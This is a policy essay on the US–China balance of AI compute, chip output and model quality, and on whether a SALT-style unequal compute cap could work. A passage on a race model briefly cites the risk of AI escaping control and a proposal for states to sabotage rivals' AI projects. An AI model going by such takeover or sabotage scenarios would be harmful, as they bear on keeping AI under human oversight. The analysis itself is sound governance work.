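The H100, which began shipping in 2022, is the usual unit for comparing chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the conversion, which divides a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's. This ignores memory and software, which affect how much of the peak speed a user gets.

The United States is far ahead by this kind of measure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The Horinger site has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

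China's share is even smaller when measured by ownership. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while five American companies owned over 70 percent. Google alone owned about a quarter, equivalent to some 5 million H100s. But the Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

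Smuggling could raise China's share substantially. Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, from reports of chips leaving legal supply chains and from evidence of their resale inside China, and the results largely overlapped. Its estimates ranged from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. If Google's 5 million was a quarter of the world total, that total was about 20 million, and China's 5 percent share was about 1 million. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips would raise China's share to about 8 percent, and adding the highest would raise it to about 13 percent.

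*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave different figures, with the United States holding about 75 percent of the computing performance in its dataset and China 15 percent. The Federal Reserve's (2026) figures for China draw on Epoch AI's data. The Federal Reserve treats them as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems and little is known about the rest.

The choice of unit matters too, as it did in 1972. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data to put China's share of compute at about 11 percent when measured in gigawatts of power, roughly double its share in H100-equivalents. Less efficient chips use more electricity for the same arithmetic, so a treaty that counted power would credit China with a larger share than one that counted operations.

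None of this changes which country is ahead. To match the 72 percent in the United States, China would need hidden compute of more than six times the customs-based estimate for China.

### Chip output and electricity

The American lead in new chips is larger than the lead in chips already installed. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million chips and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's are much more powerful, so in H100-equivalents the totals are 880,000 and 23 million. Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and would reach only 6 percent at the extremes of the estimates. Google's chips widen the gap. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice Huawei's estimated output for the whole year.

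Huawei's tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. It has relied partly on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made that year, it would reach only about 11 percent. American export controls also keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

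Huawei does better by some other measures. One of its systems links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Some AI work depends more on how fast memory can supply data than on arithmetic, and the two companies may be about equal in memory speed per dollar. But Chinese chips also have weaker software. Epoch AI describes it as prone to bugs, poorly documented and unstable, and expects that for at least the next few years Chinese developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them.

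Electricity is the only countable input in which China leads. China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010, TIME reports, but it does not have enough chips to turn this advantage into AI compute.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier.

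Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so analysts can use this lag as a proxy for the gap between the United States and China. The proxy is rough because some open-weight models are American and some good Chinese models are closed.

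The length of the lag also depends on how analysts measure it. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. Three days after Moonshot's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored nearly eight points higher. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind by release dates and almost seven months behind by scores. Its score is also uncertain and could lie between 148 and 159, a range equal to more than nine months of progress.

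By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the distance between the top American and Chinese models has "closed almost completely." Business Today (2026) reports that the best American model led by 2.7 percent in March 2026. A percentage can make a lead look smaller than it is. On Epoch AI's index, 2.7 percent of GPT-5.5's score is about four points, or between three and four months of progress. The scales differ, so this is only an illustration. It also does not settle the whole disagreement, because Stanford HAI found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, whereas Epoch AI found no Chinese model at the frontier.

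How Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, compares with American models depends on the skill tested. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (July 2026) reported that it had tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking, which is based on users' votes on models' answers. But when the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested it on offensive hacking, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI cautions that its estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

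### The United States leads in both

In late 2026 the United States has more compute than China and, by most measures, better models. In 1972, by contrast, the Soviet Union had more missile launchers and the United States had more warheads. Today China has no large lead in compute for better American models to offset.

American chip sales could help create one. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Trump administration announced plans in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China its H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for sale there. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so a million of them would give China more compute than Huawei's entire output for 2026. With more chips, China could also use its electricity. But several million H200s would still be far fewer than the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia alone was due to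 ship in 2026.

China could also gain a lead by making its own chips, though probably not soon. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to make up for its less advanced factories, but its first AI chip to use the technique isn't due until 2030. The Europe 2031 forecast assumes China will have about 15 percent of global compute by 2031. A third way to bring about the 1972 pattern would be an agreement or domestic policy that held American compute down while China kept building.

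Shares of compute could change faster than shares of launchers did. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold in the latest year make up about 60 percent of all the compute ever sold (1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6). A country that gained access to many more chips could therefore improve its position within a year or two, whereas the Soviet Union took a decade to build its ICBM force.

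### Could China offset fewer chips with better methods?

China's position today is closer to that of the United States in 1972. The United States then had fewer launchers, which others could count, but put more warheads on each one. China has fewer chips, which others can also count, and has reason to get more out of each.

Chinese companies have adapted to the shortage by, for example, processing many users' requests together and splitting the stages of producing an answer between different machines, according to SemiAnalysis. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes growing use of open-weight models that need less compute, and says that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models. But SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek still served most of its output on Western hardware and that using Huawei chips delayed the training of its next model.

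Estimates of training compute make the Chinese models look efficient. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5, released nearly six months earlier. By these estimates, Kimi K2.5 used about one-eleventh of the compute, and it scored less than two points lower. However, Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, and compute is a poor guide to capability even within one country. Epoch AI's equally speculative estimate for the American model Grok 4 is 86 times the figure for Kimi K2.5, but Grok 4 scored slightly lower.

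A better comparison is between two open-weight models that used similar compute, Alibaba's Qwen3 update of July 2025 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They came out 11 days apart, and each used about 4.8 or 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Qwen3 scored 145.8 and gpt-oss-120b 140.8. This makes a large American lead in methods less certain, but it does not show that Chinese methods are better, because the scores' uncertainty ranges overlap and OpenAI kept its best models closed.

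China also does not need the most compute in the world to train one good model. Epoch AI points out that the top AI companies do not use much of the world's AI compute. If Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents ran at 20 to 40 percent of their peak speed, they could perform GPT-5's estimated training operations in about three to seven weeks. Total compute matters more for running models for millions of users and for testing many new methods at once.

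### The break-even

If China did gain a lead in compute, how large would it have to be to cancel an American lead in methods? Suppose methods improve by a factor of g each year and the leader is L months ahead. The rival's methods are then less efficient by a factor of g^(L/12). To reach the same effective compute, the rival needs this many times the leader's physical compute:

R = g^(L/12)

The value of g is very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, with a 95 percent range of five to 14 months, according to EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, a secondary compilation. This gives a g of about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The table uses the low end of the range, a value of 3 near the middle, and 6, just above the top. It includes the faster rate because capability scores have risen more quickly since reasoning models appeared in September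 2024, although extra compute may explain part of that rise. The three values of L are Epoch AI's shortest, average and longest gaps between American and Chinese models.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | L = 4 months | L = 7 months | L = 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8.1 |

If g is 3 and the leader is four months ahead, a rival would draw level with 1.4 times the leader's compute. The Soviet margin in launchers in 1972 was nearly as large. American warheads more than offset that margin for years, but in AI a compute margin of the same size would almost cancel a four-month lead in methods. If g were 6 and the lead seven months, the rival would need 2.8 times the leader's compute. With CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lead, it would need 2.1 times as much if g is 3 and 3.3 times as much if g is 6.

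These ratios are probably too high, because L should measure only the lead in methods, while the gaps between models also reflect differences in compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year since 2010. If methods also improve threefold each year, effective compute grows about 12.3 times a year. A seven-month gap in capability then corresponds to a factor of 12.3^(7/12), or about 4.3, in effective compute. If capability depends only on effective compute, a Chinese developer with equally good methods would be seven months behind an American rival that trained with 4.3 times as much compute. The lead in methods would then be zero, and China would need only as much compute as the United States to catch up.

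The measured gaps could also understate the American lead, because they cover only models that outsiders can test. They leave out any better models and methods that American companies keep to themselves.

Copying could end a lead in methods much faster than the formula suggests. One way is distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than the leading American models, since a copied model may imitate good answers without gaining the harder skills behind them. A rival that stole the methods themselves would reduce L to zero at once, and one that stole a finished model would not need the compute to train it. By contrast, Soviet engineers who obtained the plans for an American MIRV would still have had to build the missiles and test them in flight.

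## Could a lead in AI quality justify letting a rival have more compute?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most capable AI models so that safety work could keep up. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he offers SALT as the model for a "speed limit" on AI that helps build its own successors. Few other writers on AI agreements draw on SALT, and hardly any mention multiple warheads. Fujimoto and Benz mention them once, among the Cold War developments that made deterrence unstable and led to arms control.

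None of these writers proposes an AI version of the 1972 trade, which would cap compute in both countries and give China the higher cap, with better American models making up the difference. Some of the reasoning behind the Interim Agreement applies to such a deal. But the United States had stopped adding launchers by 1972, whereas today it has far more compute than China and is still adding to it. Its lead in models is also only months long and may not outlast an agreement.

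### The case for an unequal agreement

Kissinger's staff compared the Interim Agreement with having no agreement, which by the highest projection would have left the Soviet Union with 61 percent more launchers in 1977. Compute can grow much faster. A country that doubled its compute every year would have 32 times as much after five years, so freezing a fast-growing rival could be worth far more than the 1972 freeze.

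A government also gives up little when it trades away something it does not intend to build. The United States could be in that position in AI if its companies slowed down for their own reasons. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve the model's security and alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). If American companies were going to hold back anyway, an agreement that also stopped Chinese growth would be a gain for the United States.

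The lead in quality would give the United States time to react to cheating. Suppose that under the agreement American models improve at half their usual rate, while secret Chinese work continues at the full rate. A seven-month American lead would then last 14 months. If American progress stopped, the lead would last seven months. Verification would be adequate if the United States could detect the cheating and respond within that time.

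An AI company could respond much faster than the United States could in 1972, when it needed about six years to put a new submarine to sea. If the agreement limited how companies used their chips rather than how many they owned, a company could move chips it already had from serving customers to research.

China would also need a reason to sign. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual one. A higher cap on compute might win China's consent without a threat, much as the larger number of launchers made SALT I acceptable to the Soviet Union.

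### Giving up a race the leader is winning

The 1972 deal was better for the United States than no agreement because the Soviet Union was building launchers and the United States was not. By the same comparison, the United States is better off with no deal on AI.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Avi Parrack (2026) of Forethought, a research organization, assumes that slowing down would be good for safety and asks how much it would harm American security. He puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one and considers it more important than a few months' lead in research. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which may make its research 1.9 times as fast. The United States could therefore limit the compute its companies use for research to twice China's, keep extending its lead, and use the rest for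 safety and security.

His plan would also preserve an advantage outside research. With nine times as much compute, the United States could run roughly nine times as many AI workers in its economy or armed forces, even if Chinese models were equally good. An agreement that gave China more compute would reverse this advantage as well.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* likewise concludes that the United States would not necessarily need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies. Chinese developers learn from American models and methods, which the article compares to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. It estimates that they are six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. If American companies released new models later, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and would slow down too. Limiting American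 compute would be riskier because it would use up part of the American lead, though according to the article probably not all of it.

Both analyses depend on the United States keeping its chips and its secrets. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy models or methods overnight, and says that the leading companies are not on course to secure themselves against a state. He would use a slower pace partly to improve their security. A country with weak security should be especially wary of an agreement that lets its rival have more compute, because theft could wipe out its own lead in quality.

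An unequal deal would make more sense if China were about to overtake the United States in compute. But forecasts still put China far behind in 2031. For now, the United States would be making a concession to prevent a lead that China is unlikely to gain soon.

### A lead of months and a term of years

The Interim Agreement ran for five years, and the American lead in warheads outlasted it. If, as Parrack estimates, 3.5 times the compute makes AI research 1.9 times as fast, research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. By this rough calculation, a rival with 38 percent more compute, the same margin the Soviets had in launchers, would do research about 18 percent faster and gain about two months on the leader each year.

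The rival would draw level before it caught up in methods, because its extra chips would make up for a lag of about three and a half months if methods improve threefold a year. The table shows how long the American lead would last from three starting points, assuming that the whole lead is in methods and that nobody copies.

| American lead in methods at the start | Effective compute is equal after | Rival's methods catch up after |
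|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 22 months |
| 7 months | 19 months | 39 months |
| 13.5 months | 56 months | 75 months |

With a seven-month lead, the offset would last about a year and a half. It would last nearly five years only if the United States started with the lead that ChinaTalk estimates for a scenario in which China could not follow American work. These durations are illustrations rather than forecasts, since Parrack's figure of 1.9 is only a rough estimate.

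Negotiation would use up more time. Fujimoto and Benz cite an argument by Kissinger and Graham Allison that AI may have advanced too far by the time slow negotiations finish. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate. If methods improve threefold a year, a compute limit proposed at the start of talks that long would allow almost 16 times as much effective compute by the time the parties signed it.

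A shorter agreement would avoid part of the problem. A one-year term would end before China closed a seven-month gap, and the United States could refuse to renew it. But the two governments would have to negotiate almost continuously, and China would gain less from signing.

### Proving a lead without giving it away

Both sides would need some confidence that the lead in quality really offset the rival's extra compute. The United States could tell the Soviet Union that a Poseidon missile carried ten warheads without making the missile any less useful. But if it let Chinese experts test an unreleased AI model to prove its quality, they could use the model's answers to train their own, and if it showed them the methods used to build the model, it would give away its lead.

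It is also unclear what the two sides would measure. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. A model can match American rivals at conversation but trail them badly at hacking, as Kimi K3 did. Negotiators would have to decide which of these gaps justified extra chips for the side that was behind, whereas a warhead count, though crude, gave the SALT negotiators a single number.

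Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that outside evaluators work inside each leading AI company with access like that of employees. They would check safety commitments and help assess models and training methods. He calls this the key step for making promises about pace verifiable, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in some banks. Such evaluators could learn how good an unreleased model was without publishing it. But the Chinese government would have to trust their reports, and the American government would have to be sure that none of them worked for China.

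Equipment may be easier to verify than quality. Baker's proposal relies on mechanisms built into the chips, with inspections to confirm that nobody has tampered with them. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems for nuclear weapons, although some weaker earlier systems had missed serious violations. The strong systems grew out of weaker ones. American and Soviet inspectors, for example, checked medium-range missiles before long-range ones. He therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments could expand quickly.

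Others doubt that there is time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the history of arms control "an inadequate model" and quotes Anthropic's observation that earlier verification systems took decades to build. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security company Gladstone AI, says that the technology to confidently verify a Chinese slowdown does not exist today (Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*). The newsletter Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, agrees that verification tools need work but argues that they would let the two countries slow down without trusting each other.

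An unequal agreement would need more from these tools than an equal one. With equal caps, each side could be satisfied with knowing that the other had no more chips than it did, but if the caps were unequal, the side with fewer chips would also need to know that it was still ahead in quality.

### From chips to methods

Gerard Smith warned that an arms agreement would push both sides to improve whatever it left uncontrolled, and a cap on compute would similarly push both countries to get more out of the chips they had. Besides a compute threshold that changes with efficiency, Baker gave the example of requiring developers to stop training a large model if its ability to carry out cyberattacks reached a set level on an objective test. Such a rule would apply whether the ability came from more chips or better methods, but it would cover only abilities that someone had thought to test.

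Amodei's proposed speed limit is aimed at the improvement of AI models itself. He wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in research on later models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety work. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that this is much shorter than the wait proposed for the law. If a company finished a new model every six months, a 90-day wait would keep each model out of this research for about half the time before the next one was finished.

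The wait would slow one source of better methods without capping chips, but other countries would find it hard to verify. The New Indian Express objects that nobody has built a "speedometer" for self-improvement, whereas satellites can count missiles. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. The newspaper contrasts the speed limit with the 1963 test ban treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because other countries could not reliably detect underground tests.

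An agreement that limited only what outsiders can see would cover large data centres and leave methods unrestricted. It would closely resemble the Interim Agreement, except that the larger American lead is now in the data centres that the agreement would limit.

### If a small lead can grow

In 1972 each country could still retaliate if it fell behind, so a modest lead could not make either one safe. A country that falls behind in AI may not have this protection. If better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, a lead of a few months could grow much larger. More compute would speed up this research further by letting a country run more AI researchers and experiments at once. A leader that allowed its rival more compute would therefore speed up the rival's research.

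The same process could favour the leader, whose better models would do better research. That would make the agreement harder for China to accept, because China would have to believe that its extra chips were enough to stop the American lead from growing. The United States would have to believe that those chips were not enough to reverse its lead.

The New Indian Express describes a model of such a race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, the outcome depends on the gap in capability, how much the winner gains, how much each side would lose if AI escaped control, and how sure they are that the prize exists. Depending on these factors, both countries may prefer to pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the country behind rushes to catch up. As the winner's gain increases, fewer agreements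 make sense.

This helps to explain why the precedent is weak. In 1972, the threat of retaliation kept the value of winning low. By contrast, *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A president who believed that would be reckless to let a rival have more compute.

Fujimoto and Benz describe a substitute for nuclear retaliation that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. Under their proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any country that made an aggressive bid for dominance in AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If the threat worked, a temporary lead would matter less and an unequal agreement would be safer. But a country can sabotage only a project it has found and can reach, and it must act before the project succeeds, whereas missile submarines could retaliate after an attack.

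The model also suggests a different way to reach an agreement. According to the newspaper, the country behind stops sprinting when it starts to fear losing control of AI, rather than when it runs short of chips. If both governments feared that enough, they would have reason to slow down on equal terms, without the United States having to allow China more compute.

### What legislators would see

When Senator Jackson demanded equality in 1972, he could point to the unequal missile limits stated in the agreement. An AI agreement that set a lower compute cap for the United States would be open to the same objection. To argue that better American AI made up for the difference, its defenders would have to rely on benchmark scores that analysts already dispute.

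A president who defended a compute deficit would also have to contradict testimony to Congress. In written testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) called advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that compute was likely to decide the competition. The Nixon administration could at least tell senators that launchers mattered less than warheads, but this president would have to tell them that the country could safely let its rival have more of an input that witnesses had called decisive.

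Harris considers a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. An executive agreement like the one of 1972 would not need ratification, though Nixon still had to accept Jackson's amendment. Such an agreement would work best if it were short and had few obligations, but that would also limit what it could achieve.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments are far from negotiating limits on compute. When Trump received Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, in Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said that it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese government's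 statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), otherwise describe almost the same arrangement.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings but said the two countries would not always agree (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Arms control specialists call such exchanges confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of limits.

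Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi had called for cooperation to keep AI "under human control". Bessent added that the understanding had nothing to do with competition in AI, where he wanted American companies to keep their lead.

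Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries. The H200 remained the best chip that China could buy, but Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If he is right, these sales have so far done little to increase China's share of compute.

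Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi argued in July that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and has promoted open-source models and help for developing countries, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, rejected Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and "exclude China from the global AI governance system", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

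The Chinese newspaper had some grounds for suspicion. Amodei wants to coordinate with China if possible, and his plan includes four levels of cooperation, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. But he also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake, and he supports tighter limits on chips and on copying American models (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). His company, Anthropic, goes further in a paper on the competition in 2028, arguing for measures that would give democracies a "commanding lead". A plan for China to slow down while the United States pulls further ahead has the problem Salib describes, because China would be agreeing to stay second.

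American policy groups have suggested more modest steps. The Center for American Progress (2026) expected no treaty from the September talks but wanted the two governments to start discussing how to moderate the speed of development. IFP wants them to draft joint guidelines for rapid growth in capability and prepare ways to verify them. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, with their disputes over chips and export controls still unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

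### Three designs compared

Suppose the two governments did cap the compute used for frontier research and training. The table compares equal caps, short-term unequal caps, and equal caps that fall as methods improve. The American cap starts at 100 units. American methods start seven months ahead and improve threefold a year, and extra compute speeds up research by as much as Parrack estimates. Each ratio is American effective compute divided by Chinese, so a number below 1 means China is ahead. The last column shows what would happen if China copied American methods on the first day.

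| Design | Chinese cap at the start | Ratio at the start | After 1 year | After 5 years | If China copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal caps | 100 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Unequal caps, one-year term | 138 | 1.4 | 1.1 | Expired | 0.7 |
| Unequal caps, renewed for five years | 138 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Equal caps, cut to a third each year | 100 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Unequal caps are worse for the United States than equal caps in every column. It would still be slightly ahead when a one-year agreement expired, but renewing the same terms would put China well ahead within five years. If China copied American methods, equal caps would leave the two countries level, while unequal caps would put China ahead immediately.

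Equal caps would already be a large American concession. China now has about a ninth of American compute by Parrack's estimate, so equal caps would allow it much more than it has, although it would still have to obtain the chips. The United States seems to have little reason to offer China a higher cap than its own. An American cap twice as high as China's would be closer to the present balance, but China would probably see it as the permanent second place that Salib expects it to refuse.

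Fixed caps would not slow AI down much. Better methods alone would triple each country's effective compute every year, multiplying it by 243 over five years. Cutting the caps by two-thirds each year would cancel this growth, but a limit that began at 81,000 H100-equivalents, the estimated size of China's Horinger site, would fall to 3,000 after three years and about 330 after five. Baker's optimism about verification applies to training that needs thousands of specialized chips, and a few hundred would be much easier to hide.

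A fixed schedule of cuts would also depend on how fast methods improve, which is poorly known. If the schedule assumed threefold improvement a year but methods improved sixfold, effective compute would double annually and reach 32 times its starting level after five years. If they improved only 1.8-fold, effective compute would shrink to about 8 percent of its starting level over the same period. Smaller caps might also slow research, in which case the cuts would need to be gentler.

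The two governments could instead adjust the caps every few months using tests of actual models. This would follow progress more closely than a schedule, but each adjustment would reopen the negotiation. The country with the best methods would also have a reason to hide its latest improvements, since reporting them would lower its own cap.
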